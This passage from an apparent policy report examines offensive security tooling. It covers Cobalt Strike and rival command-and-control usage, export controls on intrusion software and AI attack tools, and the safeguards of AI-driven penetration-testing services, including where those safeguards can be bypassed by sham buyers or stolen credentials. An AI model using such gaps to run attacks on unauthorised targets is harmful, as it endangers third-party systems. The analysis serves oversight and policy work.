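The takedown times are also incomplete. They begin at detection, so they exclude the time a server ran before anyone noticed it. A server that nobody took down has no takedown time and may be missing from the average. This matters most where providers don't cooperate. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) located 42% of the Cobalt Strike servers it tracked in 2025 in mainland China and another 16% in Hong Kong. Three Chinese cloud companies hosted more than a third of the world total. Bob Erdman, who leads research and development at Fortra, told ITPro that he expected some unauthorised servers to move to places where the company and the police would find them harder to reach. The combined share of China and Hong Kong rose from about 56% to 58% in 2025, so most of that concentration predated that year.

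Independent counts of Cobalt Strike show a smaller decline. Recorded Future found that Cobalt Strike accounted for more than half of the servers running offensive security tools in 2025, down from about two thirds in 2024. It attributed the drop partly to slightly fewer Cobalt Strike detections and partly to its own decision to track more competing tools. Bridewell recorded 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, at least 34% fewer than the year before, but elsewhere in the same report it gives a 2025 total of more than 6,000, which would mean little or no decline.

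These counts don't disprove Fortra's claim. Neither company separates cracked copies from licensed ones, so a steady number of legitimate servers would hide part of any drop in abuse. The two years Fortra measured also began in 2023, so some of the decline may have come before 2024. And a count of every address seen during a year doesn't fall when servers are removed faster. It may rise if attackers replace each lost server with a new one, so there could be fewer servers on a typical day but a similar number over the year. The independent figures do show that Cobalt Strike has not become a minor tool, since Recorded Future still ranked it first in 2025, as it had every year since 2022.

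### Whether attackers moved to other tools

Bridewell's figures give the clearest view of the alternatives. Sliver, Havoc and AdaptixC2 are free command-and-control programs.

| Tool | Share of tracked attack-tool servers, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Servers tracked, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 42% | 38.4% | 3,944 |
| Sliver | about 15% | 23.2% | 2,381 |
| Havoc | not given | 4.7% | about 480 |
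| Brute Ratel | 4% | 3.1% | 315 |
| AdaptixC2 | not tracked | 1.5% | 153 |

Sliver's share of the servers Bridewell tracked rose by half between 2024 and 2025, mainly because there were fewer servers of other kinds. The total fell from just over 15,000 to 10,272. Sliver had 15 per cent of the 2024 total, or about 2,250 servers, and gained only a hundred or so. If Bridewell's lower count for Cobalt Strike is right, about 2,000 Cobalt Strike servers disappeared over the same period. This makes it less certain that attackers were abandoning Cobalt Strike for Sliver, which is free. Some may have stopped, but others may have hidden their servers better, which Bridewell acknowledges is a growing problem for its tracking.

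Recorded Future instead placed Metasploit second, ahead of Sliver. Its fastest-growing tools included Supershell and RedGuard, which rose from about 2% of servers to 5%. The two companies scan in different ways and cover different lists of tools, so their percentages aren't interchangeable. Both found more variety below first place but no single successor to Cobalt Strike.

Brute Ratel did not replace Cobalt Strike either, although a cracked version had been available since 2022. Bridewell found that Brute Ratel's share shrank in 2025. It still had capable users, including Black Basta and Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

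The most recent change is the apparent growth of AdaptixC2. In each of the last three months of 2025, Bridewell tracked more AdaptixC2 servers than Havoc or Brute Ratel servers. In December it tracked 93, compared with 65 for Havoc and 63 for Brute Ratel. Bridewell only began looking for AdaptixC2 during 2025, so the yearly total understates its use, and some of the growth may reflect better detection. But Recorded Future also saw AdaptixC2 enter the top twenty that year, and Bridewell found the ransomware groups Akira, Fog and Black Basta using it. These groups did not have to pass a licence check, and AdaptixC2's developers have no customer list to remove them from.

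## Export controls on intrusion software

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. For attack tools, this lets the government vet buyers that otherwise only the vendor would check. But export rules apply only to what crosses a border, and governments wrote the main ones with spyware in mind, before AI agents could run an attack.

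### What the Wassenaar entry controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, is an agreement among 42 states on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. Its members include the United States, Russia and almost all EU countries. Members agree on the control lists by consensus, then each writes them into its own law and decides which licences to grant. China and Israel are not members, although Israel follows the lists voluntarily.

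In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on intrusion software to its export control list. Journalists and researchers had reported that European companies, among them Hacking Team and the makers of FinFisher, sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The entry's definition of intrusion software has two parts, and a program must satisfy both.

1. It is "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or to defeat "protective countermeasures" on a computer or network-capable device. Those countermeasures are techniques that ensure code runs safely, such as sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine.
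2. It extracts data or information from the device, modifies system or user data, or modifies "the standard execution path of a program or process" so that instructions from outside can run.

The definition excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and software that owners install to track their equipment.

The Wassenaar entries control the systems, equipment and software that generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology (know-how) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. In Cobalt Strike's case, the beacon on the victim's machine may be intrusion software, while the program that creates the beacon and sends it orders is the controlled item. If the entries covered intrusion software itself, someone who carried an infected laptop across a border might need a licence, and so might an analyst who emailed a malware sample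 to a colleague abroad.

This wording fits some AI attack tools better than others. A harness built to choose exploits, deliver them and control the compromised machines looks much like the software the entry describes. A general-purpose language model does not resemble that software, even if it can write the same exploits, because it wasn't specially designed for that purpose. An agent that logs in with a stolen password can do serious damage and may not need intrusion software, since a password check is not one of the countermeasures in the definition.

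### The American draft of 2015

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs these controls, published a draft rule in May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every destination except Canada, with very few exceptions. BIS stated in the explanatory text that the entry covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses. It also proposed to refuse licences by default for any item that had or supported zero-day capabilities, meaning attacks on flaws that the manufacturer doesn't yet know about. Exploit frameworks let users add new exploits, so almost any of them arguably supports such attacks.

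The draft drew more than 250 comments, most of them hostile. The control on technology worried researchers most. BIS maintained that a description of a flaw was not a controlled item. But a useful report often explains how to exploit the flaw, and that explanation could count as know-how for developing intrusion software. A researcher might then have needed a licence to warn a foreign manufacturer about a flaw in its product.

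American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so two colleagues in the same office might have needed a licence to discuss an exploit if one of them was a foreign national. Google, which has security staff in many countries, warned that it could need thousands of licences, perhaps tens of thousands.

Events in Japan, which had already adopted the 2013 entries, suggested that the fear had some basis. In September 2015 Hewlett-Packard stopped sponsoring a Tokyo contest where researchers demonstrate attacks on phones and give the details to the manufacturers. The organiser blamed the legal difficulty of moving that information across borders.

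BIS never put the draft into force. In March 2016 the US government said it would ask the other Wassenaar members to change the entry itself, since much of the problem came from the text that all the members had agreed on.

### What the members exempted in 2017

The members agreed on the main changes in December 2017, which exempted vulnerability disclosure and cyber incident response from the technology controls. Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it. Both exemptions depend on the purpose of the exchange, so a researcher can send a working exploit to a manufacturer to help fix the flaw, but selling the same file to a broker is still controlled.

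The members also exempted software that only delivers updates, if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises them and the updated software is not an attack tool. The entry previously covered software for the "operation" of intrusion software and for communicating with it. The new text refers instead to "command and control", which describes the attacker's end of the connection more precisely.

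The exemptions don't cover penetration-testing products, so a tool that generates and delivers intrusion software is still on the control list even if its buyers are honest. Each government has to decide how easily those buyers can get it.

### The American rule in force

BIS issued its rule in October 2021, and it took effect on 7 March 2022 after a delay. Three control entries matter most for testing tools. Entry 4A005 covers systems and equipment, 4D004 covers software, and 4E001.c covers technology for developing intrusion software. All three require a licence for every country except Canada, as the 2015 draft did.

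License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) lets exporters make most sales without applying for a license. The exporter has to know where the buyer is and whether the buyer is a government. BIS sorts countries into lettered groups. Group D contains countries that raise concerns about national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes, and Group E contains those under the strictest embargoes, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba.

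| Where the buyer is | Government buyer | Private buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Outside Groups D and E, such as Germany or Japan | ACE applies | ACE applies |
| In Group D only for weapons proliferation, such as Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates | Licence needed, with narrow exceptions | ACE applies |
| In Group D for national security or an arms embargo, such as China | Licence needed, with narrow exceptions | Licence needed, except for some buyers and purposes |
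| In Group E | Licence needed | Licence needed |

In countries such as China, ACE allows exports to favoured private buyers, which are banks, insurers, medical institutions and the subsidiaries of American companies. It also allows exports to other private parties there for vulnerability disclosure and incident response. In places such as Israel and Taiwan, the narrow exceptions for governments allow police to receive certain evidence of an attack and national response teams to receive tools for dealing with one.

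An exporter can never use ACE if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item against a system without the owner's permission. The same condition separates a penetration test from a crime, but here the seller has to apply it in advance. The rule doesn't require the seller to inspect each test the customer runs.

A "government end user" can also be a person acting on a government's behalf. Microsoft objected that this would slow cooperation with foreign researchers, because a company would have to find out whether each one was acting for a government. BIS kept the restriction in its final version in May 2022, reasoning that people working for these countries' governments were the recipients it wanted to review.

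### The European version

The EU adopted the 2013 entries at the end of 2014, more than seven years before the American rule took effect. They are now in Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, which applies in every member state, and use the same definition and entry numbers. Companies can generally move these tools between EU countries without a licence, but need authorisation from national authorities to send them outside the EU. The EU has some general authorisations for lower-risk exports, but none written for security work, as ACE is. It also has no general counterpart to the American rule on sharing technology with a foreign colleague inside the country, and that absence may partly explain why the 2013 entries caused less alarm in Europe.

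Article 5 goes further than the American entries because it covers products that are not on any list. If an authority tells a company that its cyber-surveillance product may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights, the company needs an authorisation to export it. A company that learns of such a use through its own checks must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require an authorisation. The article covers products specially designed for covert surveillance of people, so it applies readily to spyware. It would be harder to apply to a tool for testing the security of a bank's servers, even if a police force bought it to spy on journalists.

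### One product and three sales

Suppose an American company sells a security testing product whose AI agents look for flaws, choose exploits, deliver them and control the machines they enter. The company first has to classify the product for export. It probably belongs in entry 4D004 because it delivers and commands intrusion software. A product that only scanned for flaws and reported them would probably fall outside the intrusion software entries.

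Encryption complicates the classification because almost all command-and-control software encrypts its traffic. Under the American rule, the encryption entries usually take precedence if a product falls under both those and the intrusion software entries. The encryption entries have their own licence exception, which requires a classification request to BIS and regular sales reports for products that can attack networks. This probably explains why Rapid7 began to review foreign requests for Metasploit Pro in April 2015, a month before BIS published its draft rule on intrusion software. For simplicity, the example uses a product whose encryption does not bring it under the encryption entries.

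If a German bank installs an American attack tool on its own servers, the software has left the United States, so the licence requirement applies. Licence exception ACE covers the sale because Germany is outside Country Groups D and E and the seller has no reason to expect unauthorised attacks. A government-owned German bank would also qualify. If the bank later sends a copy to its branch in Shanghai, it re-exports an American product. ACE can cover that too, since banks are among the favoured buyers, but the bank would also need to comply with EU law because the copy is leaving the Union.

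Saudi Arabia is a restricted country, so a vendor that wants to sell the product to a Saudi police agency has to apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse. A private Saudi company could receive the product under ACE, but the police are a government end user. A private dealer who buys on behalf of the police doesn't avoid the restriction, though this rule is weak in practice because the vendor has to discover whom the dealer represents.

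**The customer uses the product as a hosted service.** The product stays on the company's servers, and the customer enters targets and reads the results through a website. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, BIS has generally treated such access as a service, not an export of the software, so the intrusion entries would probably not require a licence for either the bank or the police agency. Sanctions and rules against supporting foreign military intelligence could still forbid the work. A licence may also be needed if the customer must install a component that runs attacks from inside its network, because the vendor would then be sending software abroad. EU law is less clear, because its definition of export includes making software available electronically to people outside the Union.

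The largest gap in these rules for AI tools is hosted access. A foreign police force could use a browser to direct the same attacks that it would need a licence to run from its own building. The vendor can still cut off such a customer, and a government can act against a particular product, as the United States did in June 2026 with an export order covering two of Anthropic's AI models.

If the company published the whole product on GitHub as open-source code, the export rules would largely stop applying. American law does not control software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, though it requires notice for some unusual encryption. The Wassenaar lists and EU law similarly exempt software in the public domain. These exemptions would not cover a paid edition with private modules, even if most of its code came from a public project. The Saudi police could therefore download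 the free version without a licence, but the company would need government approval to sell them the paid one.

### China's Announcement No. 48

China keeps a list of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries proposed in Announcement No. 48 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026) to add 40 technologies to the list. Twenty-three concern AI, and the others concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries asked for comments on the draft list and, from the same day, required exporters to register certain transfers.

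#### The draft list

Two of the proposed controls directly concern cyberattacks. Chinese ministries would ban the export of 14 technologies, including AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and restrict the export of 26, including AI-assisted discovery of vulnerabilities, according to Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview with a commerce ministry spokesperson. The spokesperson said attackers could use the malicious-code technology against critical infrastructure, defence and government systems, or to get around national security defences. Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026) reports that the proposed ban also covers models trained on Chinese "core data", a legal category for the country's most sensitive data.

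The draft treats finding a flaw more leniently than writing code to exploit it. That makes sense in principle, because defenders need to find flaws too. But a penetration test usually involves both, and honest testers also use tools such as Metasploit Pro to alter their code so that it gets past antivirus software. If the prohibition covers any AI that changes attack code to avoid detection, a Chinese company might be unable to export the technology behind a legitimate testing product, even with a licence.

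The spokesperson said that most of the proposed entries include specific technical indicators. A detailed account in the magazine Southern Window, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), gives numbers for models and agents but none for the two cyber entries. A large model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- its makers used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training;
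- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

The agent thresholds could matter more to the makers of attack frameworks, because they depend on what the software can do, whatever its purpose. By Southern Window's account, an agent technology would be restricted if it could do any of the following:

- divide a job into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in the division and 90% success on the steps;
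- coordinate at least 60 agents at once, with 85% consistency and in no more than twice the time a single agent needs;
- use at least 200 outside tools, choosing the right one 90% of the time and succeeding 90% of the time when it combines three or more.

An attack framework could meet one of these tests without writing any malicious code. The results could also be disputed, because they would depend on who chose the target. An agent might succeed on 90% of steps against a practice network and far fewer against a well-defended one.

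#### What is outside the draft

The draft excludes technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Releasing AI technology as open source for the first time would count as an export, but the ministry's spokesperson said it would qualify for automatic licensing, with approval almost as soon as the exporter reports it. American law has no such step for most software. The spokesperson did not explain in the interview whether automatic licensing would extend to technology on the prohibited list, which a Chinese programmer would need to know before publishing an AI attack framework.

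Beijing's proposals treat hosted access much as the United States does. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through a programming interface. The spokesperson also excluded websites, apps, online software services and lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model for a customer abroad counts as an export, though a company that installs one on its own cloud servers abroad may qualify for an automatic licence. The interview concerns large models and does not address online services built to generate malicious code.

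The exemption for public technology matters immediately for GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August and made available for download two weeks later. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that US government evaluators found it the most capable open-weight model they had tested for cyber work. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 completed 50 of 410 attempts to exploit software, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview. The draft doesn't name GLM-5.3. The model's files were public before October, so new controls would do little about the copies already abroad.

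#### The registration duty already in force

From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a technology on the draft list has to register first on the commerce ministry's website. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete on that date. Announcement No. 48 names three situations in which exporters must register, and the ministry can add others by notice:

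- they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- they license a technology in China for use abroad;
- the technology's owner, or whoever controls it, changes to a foreign party.

The third situation resembles the case of Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April 2026, Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal. According to Southern Window, the case helped bring about the new controls.

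Exporters have to identify themselves, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. The announcement doesn't require them to wait for approval. A company exporting malicious-code technology therefore has to register under the announcement but does not yet face the proposed ban, although other Chinese laws may still forbid the deal.

Registration has not stopped ordinary business. By 22 October the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and gone ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster. The commentary says registration is meant to show in advance what companies want to export. It was written to reassure the industry, and neither example involves an attack tool.

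The list did not take effect when comments closed on 15 November. EconoTimes noted on 22 October that the ministries had not issued a final catalogue, and it isn't yet clear what they have done with the comments. In earlier revisions, a draft from December 2022 became final about a year later, and one from January 2025 took a little over six months.

### Evidence of what the rules have changed

Little public information exists on how often governments refuse to license these tools. American law keeps individual licence applications confidential, and BIS's published totals are too broad to show what happened to testing products. In 2017 a group of journalists led by the Dutch outlet De Correspondent collected figures from EU governments on exports of surveillance technology since 2014 and found at least 317 approvals and 14 refusals. The figures include equipment for intercepting phone calls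 as well as intrusion software. They exclude deals that sellers abandoned because they expected a refusal, so the refusal rate of about 4% is a poor measure of the rules' effect.

Governments have enforced the controls against spyware companies in a few cases. In 2016, after a leak had exposed Hacking Team's customers, Italy withdrew the company's general permission to export and required it to apply separately for each sale outside the EU. In May 2023, German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. Both companies were already notorious before the authorities acted, largely because of leaks and outside researchers' work.

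Prosecutors in the United States have relied on laws other than the export controls on intrusion software. Three former American intelligence and military personnel, who had run hacking operations for a company in the United Arab Emirates, agreed in 2021 to pay almost $1.7 million to settle charges under arms-export and computer-crime laws. Peter Williams, a former manager at an American defence contractor, sold exploits to a Russian broker and pleaded guilty in 2025 to stealing trade secrets. There seems to be no publicly known conviction for selling a penetration-testing product in breach of the intrusion-software controls.

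There is also no good evidence that these controls have kept attack tools from criminals. Conti obtained Cobalt Strike through a legitimate company, which a licensing officer might have approved as easily as the vendor did. A buyer who sets up a sham company in the vendor's own country may never trigger an export check. The controls are more likely to stop a foreign police force or intelligence agency that buys under its own name, which is closer to the problem governments set out to solve in 2013.

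### A voluntary alternative

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in February 2024 to bring together governments, companies and researchers to address the market for commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice for states, which more than twenty governments have endorsed. The code calls for states to control exports, set rules for their own agencies' use of these tools, buy only from responsible vendors, and protect legitimate security research. Export law deals mainly with sellers, but the code also covers governments as customers. A government can punish a careless vendor by refusing to buy from it, without proving that the vendor broke a licence condition. However, the code is not legally binding and carries no penalties, so a state that ignores it risks little more than criticism from other states.

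## Commercial automated testing platforms: proof of authority, scope limits and logs

Several companies sell automated attacks as a service. The customer names the systems it wants tested, and the vendor's software looks for flaws, breaks in and reports how it did so. Many of these products are hosted services, which export controls largely don't cover, so vendors are left to do most of the checking.

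XBOW and Aikido sell web application tests run by AI agents. Horizon3.ai's NodeZero attacks whole networks, from outside or inside. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, has a testing product called Security Agent. Pentera sells a hosted product, Surface, and an installed one, Core. The Surface contract makes AI features optional, so some of this automation may work without a language model.

### Who can buy

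To try NodeZero for free, a new user gives a business email address and company details and sets up two-factor login, according to Horizon3.ai's *Log In or Register an Account*. Horizon3.ai refuses shared mailing-list addresses, which helps tie each account to one person. But a criminal can register a domain and create a business address on it within minutes. The sham companies that bought Brute Ratel could probably have passed this check.

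The paid product is a bigger obstacle. AWS Marketplace lists NodeZero's Core package at $25,000 for 500 assets, such as machines and domains. That price would deter a casual intruder, but the Conti gang paid more than twice as much for Cobalt Strike.

Only employees with an email address at one of the customer's own domains may use Pentera Surface. The customer must also warrant that it is not on the US sanctions list or in an embargoed country. Fortra checks such lists itself before it sells Cobalt Strike. Pentera may do the same, but its contract relies on the customer's warranty.

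XBOW's *Terms and Conditions* forbid customers from using the service for anyone else's benefit, and Pentera doesn't let customers offer its software as an outsourced service. A consultancy that tests other companies' systems would need different terms.

### Proof that the customer owns the target

The best checks require the customer to do something that only a person in control of the target should be able to do. AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes the procedure for AWS Security Agent, which tests only domains that have passed it:

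1. The customer enters a domain, such as example.com.
2. AWS generates a unique code.
3. The customer adds the code to the domain's DNS records, the public directory entries that direct visitors to the right server. Alternatively, the customer puts it in a file on the web server.
4. AWS looks for the code and allows testing if it finds it.

Aikido accepts the same kinds of proof and requires them "to prevent abuse", according to its *Domain Verification*. The check should stop a stranger with no access to the target, but it tests for control, which someone can have without permission. Someone who has stolen an administrator's password can add the DNS record, and someone who has broken into the web server can upload the file. AWS reasons that only owners and authorised administrators can create such a file, but intruders sometimes can too, and companies buy penetration tests because of that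 risk.

The AWS procedure also has two shortcuts. First, a customer that has verified example.com can test billing.example.com and every other subdomain without further proof, even though a company can point a subdomain at a server that somebody else runs. Second, a customer that has permission but can't complete the check can ask AWS staff to approve the target manually, if it gives a business reason and explains why it is entitled to run the test. Some such exception is hard to avoid, since a company may have its host's written permission but be unable to edit the host's records. However, it means that someone must again judge whether a stranger is telling the truth.

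Horizon3.ai relies more on the customer's own statements. NodeZero first searches for the customer's internet-facing systems, and a user then marks the ones it may attack. The user must explicitly approve any subdomains found automatically, according to *Authorize Assets*. Before the attack begins, the user ticks a box to confirm that they have the legal authority to run it, as *Start an External Pentest* explains. For an internal test, *Documentation Home* requires the customer to set up a machine inside its own network that communicates with Horizon3.ai's platform. This makes a customer unlikely to test the wrong company by accident, but it is weaker evidence of permission, because an intruder already inside the network might be able to set up the same machine.

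With Surface, Pentera compiles a list of internet-facing systems that appear to belong to the customer. The customer must review the list and confirm which systems it owns, and Pentera excludes any that the customer says it does not own. Under the same contract, Pentera does no such verification for an add-on called Pentera Apps. Submitting a target counts as the customer's confirmation that it may test that target.

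XBOW's terms require customers to obey the law but don't specifically require them to promise that they own their targets. Customers who bought XBOW tests through the compliance software company Vanta in 2025 had to state that they owned the website and consented to the test. XBOW may also check ownership in ways not listed in its terms.

### Scope limits in software

A human tester reads the scope and tries to stay within it. An automated platform can enforce part of the scope by blocking connections. XBOW's *Scope configuration* gives the customer three settings for each domain:

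- **Attackable:** XBOW tests the domain for flaws.
- **Allow Visit:** XBOW can load pages from the domain but doesn't attack it. This suits an outside login service that the application needs.
- **Blocked:** XBOW can't connect to the domain. Any domain that the customer hasn't listed is blocked too.

XBOW enforces these rules at the network level, so a forbidden connection should fail whatever the AI agent decides to do. Customers can also block particular pages. They can enter exclusions in a list of priorities too, but XBOW warns that it can't guarantee its agents will never touch the areas listed there. XBOW could therefore test a payment page that a customer had put on that list and assumed was off limits.

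Aikido likewise lets its agents attack some domains and reach others without attacking them, but blocks all other connections, according to its *Safety Measures*.

NodeZero's limits are more flexible. If a user excludes a port (a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections), NodeZero's port scanners skip it, but its other tools may still target common ports. *Start an External Pentest* describes a setting called Expanded Scope, which lets the software use a machine it has broken into to reach others outside the original scope. Users can add particular parts of the network, exclude others, or include all the address ranges reserved for private networks.

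Expanded Scope has a good purpose, since a real intruder wouldn't stop at the first machine. But every organisation uses the same private address ranges, so a private address doesn't show who owns the machine. If the customer's network connects to a partner's, a test that includes every private address could reach the partner's systems unless the customer knows about the connection in advance and excludes them. Pentera Apps raises a similar issue because it looks for more systems connected to the target the customer submitted. Pentera makes the customer responsible for those as well.

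### Risky actions and human approval

NodeZero users choose which kinds of flaw the software may try to exploit and can limit how long it runs. For web applications, they also set testing rules and how fast NodeZero sends requests. Horizon3.ai prefers harmless evidence, such as a test post or made-up data, to changing customers' real data, according to its *Safety and Impact*.

Aikido warns that its tests are potentially destructive, and its *Scope of Assessment* tells customers to run them only on systems that are not in live use and hold no real customer data. This is probably the most effective protection against an outage, but tests on a copy may miss flaws that exist only in the live system.

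Surface customers must review and approve any exploitation before it begins. NodeZero users approve it when they configure and start the test. Most respondents to CREST's survey wanted the client's explicit approval for autonomous actions. A setting chosen in advance arguably meets that standard, but the client is approving a type of attack before anyone knows which machines the software will use it on.

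### Logs and stop controls

NodeZero users can watch a test as it happens. *Real-Time View (RTV)* describes a timeline that shows the time, type, status and severity of each action. If an alarm goes off during the test, security staff can search for the address involved to find out whether NodeZero caused it. For most kinds of test, the display also lists the changes NodeZero has made to the customer's systems and whether it has reversed them.

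A second record, Horizon3.ai's *Audit Log*, covers the people who use the account. It lists sign-ins, tests, and changes to configuration and permissions. Only the customer's administrators can read it. The portal keeps 90 days of entries, and administrators can download up to three years. They can also see when and why Horizon3.ai's staff entered the account, such as for support or sales, but not their names.

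These records help the customer, but an outsider whose server is attacked by mistake can't open them and has to work out where the attack came from. According to XBOW's *Reference*, XBOW publishes the addresses it tests from so that customers can let its traffic through their firewalls. An outsider could use the same list to identify or block the traffic. NodeZero's traffic would be harder for an outsider to trace, because NodeZero uses an address that it keeps only for the length of the test and will email to the user who started it.

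Users can pause or stop a NodeZero test of a web application from a menu. Horizon3.ai and XBOW may also suspend a customer if they reasonably determine that it is using the service for illegal activities. Pentera's contract for Surface doesn't list attacks on outsiders as a separate ground for suspension, but Pentera could probably suspend a customer for them under its right to prevent material harm to itself. It may also suspend the service if the law requires it or a government asks.

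### Misuse and liability in the contracts

The contracts put most of the risk of a wrong target on the customer. Under Horizon3.ai's *Terms of Service and License Agreement* (2026), customers define the scope and are solely responsible for getting permission for external tests and for meeting the conditions of third parties, such as hosting companies. If somebody sues Horizon3.ai over a use that the agreement doesn't allow, the customer has to defend the company and pay any damages. XBOW has a similar clause. Pentera's clause covers any liability arising from the targets a customer submits to Surface.

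The customer's promises may also protect a vendor under criminal law. The basic British offence requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, so a vendor deceived by a customer can cite the signed promise as evidence that it believed it had consent. An earlier Horizon3.ai contract, *Standard Terms of Service as a Subscription*, acknowledges that the company's intrusions "may otherwise constitute a trespass" or break the law.

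Each company also limits what customers can claim from it, generally to the previous twelve months' fees. Suppose a retailer pays $25,000 for NodeZero and loses a day's sales because a test crashes its website. The retailer could recover at most $25,000, and probably nothing for the lost sales, unless Horizon3.ai had been grossly negligent or dishonest.

These terms give a genuine company a strong reason to check its list of targets, but they do little to deter a fraudster who signs with a stolen identity, because the vendor would have nobody to claim against.

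### A test with two wrong targets

Suppose the retailer owns example.com and asks for tests of three systems: its own website, a supplier's ordering portal at the supplier's domain, and a cloud server at old.example.com. The retailer stopped renting the server last year, and the cloud company has given the server's internet address to another customer. The retailer forgot to delete the DNS record, so old.example.com still points to that address.

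| Check | Retailer's website | Supplier's portal | Old cloud server |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: code in the DNS records | Passes | Fails, because the retailer can't edit the supplier's records | Passes along with the rest of example.com |
| NodeZero: user approves each system and confirms legal authority | Passes | Passes unless the user notices | Passes unless the user notices |
| Pentera Surface: customer confirms the list of systems | Passes | Passes if the customer wrongly claims it | Passes if the customer still thinks it rents the server |
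| Pentera Apps: customer's submission counts as confirmation | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The supplier's portal is the easier mistake to catch, as long as it has its own domain. If the retailer had given it a name such as orders.example.com, it would pass the AWS check too. NodeZero would prompt the user to approve the subdomain separately. It also warns about some systems that outside companies host, though the user can confirm and continue.

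NodeZero's check for changed addresses does not catch the old server. By default, NodeZero drops a domain from the test if its name resolves to a different address than it did when the software first found it, according to *Authorize Assets*. Here the name and address have not changed, only the tenant. If the retailer had labelled the address "dynamic", NodeZero would have kept the domain in scope even if the address had changed.

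Network-level enforcement doesn't help if the customer enters the wrong target. If the retailer tells XBOW to attack the old server, the software will keep the agents on that server, even though it belongs to someone else. XBOW's default settings are more useful if the retailer enters only its own website and XBOW comes across the other two. It would mark them Allow Visit, and its agents would not attack them unless the retailer changed the setting or added a rule covering all its subdomains.

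If the test goes ahead, the new tenant may notice unusual traffic and block it. If it doesn't, the retailer could receive a report explaining how to break into another company's server. Comparing the test's targets with the cloud company's current list of the retailer's addresses would prevent this. NodeZero already lets customers connect their AWS accounts, so this check seems feasible for servers hosted on AWS.

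### Hosted and installed products

When a vendor runs the test on its own servers, it can see the targets and cut the customer off. Horizon3.ai can probably do this for internal tests too, because the machine in the customer's network has to communicate with the company's platform.

Core gives Pentera less control. Pentera's *Core Plus*, the licence for the product, lets customers install and use the software only on machines they own, lease or substantially control. It doesn't give Pentera the right to monitor the tests. When the licence ends, customers must uninstall every copy and certify that they have erased or returned the software. An honest company will presumably comply, but someone who has stolen a copy has no reason to. Pentera may also restrict use in other ways, perhaps through checks in the software, but criminals removed such a check from Brute Ratel.

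A hosted vendor can see the tests its customers run, but this is useful only if somebody acts on it. Horizon3.ai's *Terms of Service and License Agreement* lets the company monitor customers, investigate violations and cooperate with the police, but doesn't oblige it to watch every test. XBOW keeps activity logs that it may use to investigate abuse. The terms of Horizon3.ai, XBOW and Pentera give no figures for refused buyers, suspended accounts or tests that left their scope, so they don't show how often the vendors catch misuse.

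### How much the harness adds

A hosted vendor also keeps its harness away from customers. This matters more if a criminal couldn't get similar results by connecting a model to ordinary tools. Ridge Security, which sells automated testing, ran eight AI models through its own harness in 2026. It carried out 96 tests against deliberately vulnerable systems, an average of 12 for each model. ReversingLabs' *Why the smartest LLMs are not-so-smart pen testers* gives some of the results:

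| Model | Coverage | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 77% | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | $217 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | about $5.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | not given | $2.32 |

ReversingLabs concludes that performance depends far more on the system around the model than on the model. The benchmark can't establish that, because all eight models used the same harness. The gap between 77% and 52% reflects differences between the models, and perhaps chance, since there were so few runs. To measure how much the harness contributes, Ridge would have to run one model with several harnesses, or with only basic tools. Ridge also has a commercial interest in showing that the harness matters.

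The results do show that a cheap model can achieve a lot in a harness built for the job. Gemini 3 Flash reached more than four fifths of Claude Opus 4.6's coverage at about a fortieth of the cost. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, produced the most findings for the amount of text it processed. A criminal who obtained a good harness might therefore not need the most expensive models, and could run an open-weight one without passing a model provider's identity check.

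A customer might also try to reproduce a hosted harness by training a model on records of its attacks. Horizon3.ai's terms forbid customers from training any AI system on NodeZero's output, including its logs and attack data. The ban also protects the company from competitors, and it would be hard to enforce against a customer that trained a model privately.

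## OpenAI's verified access for security work

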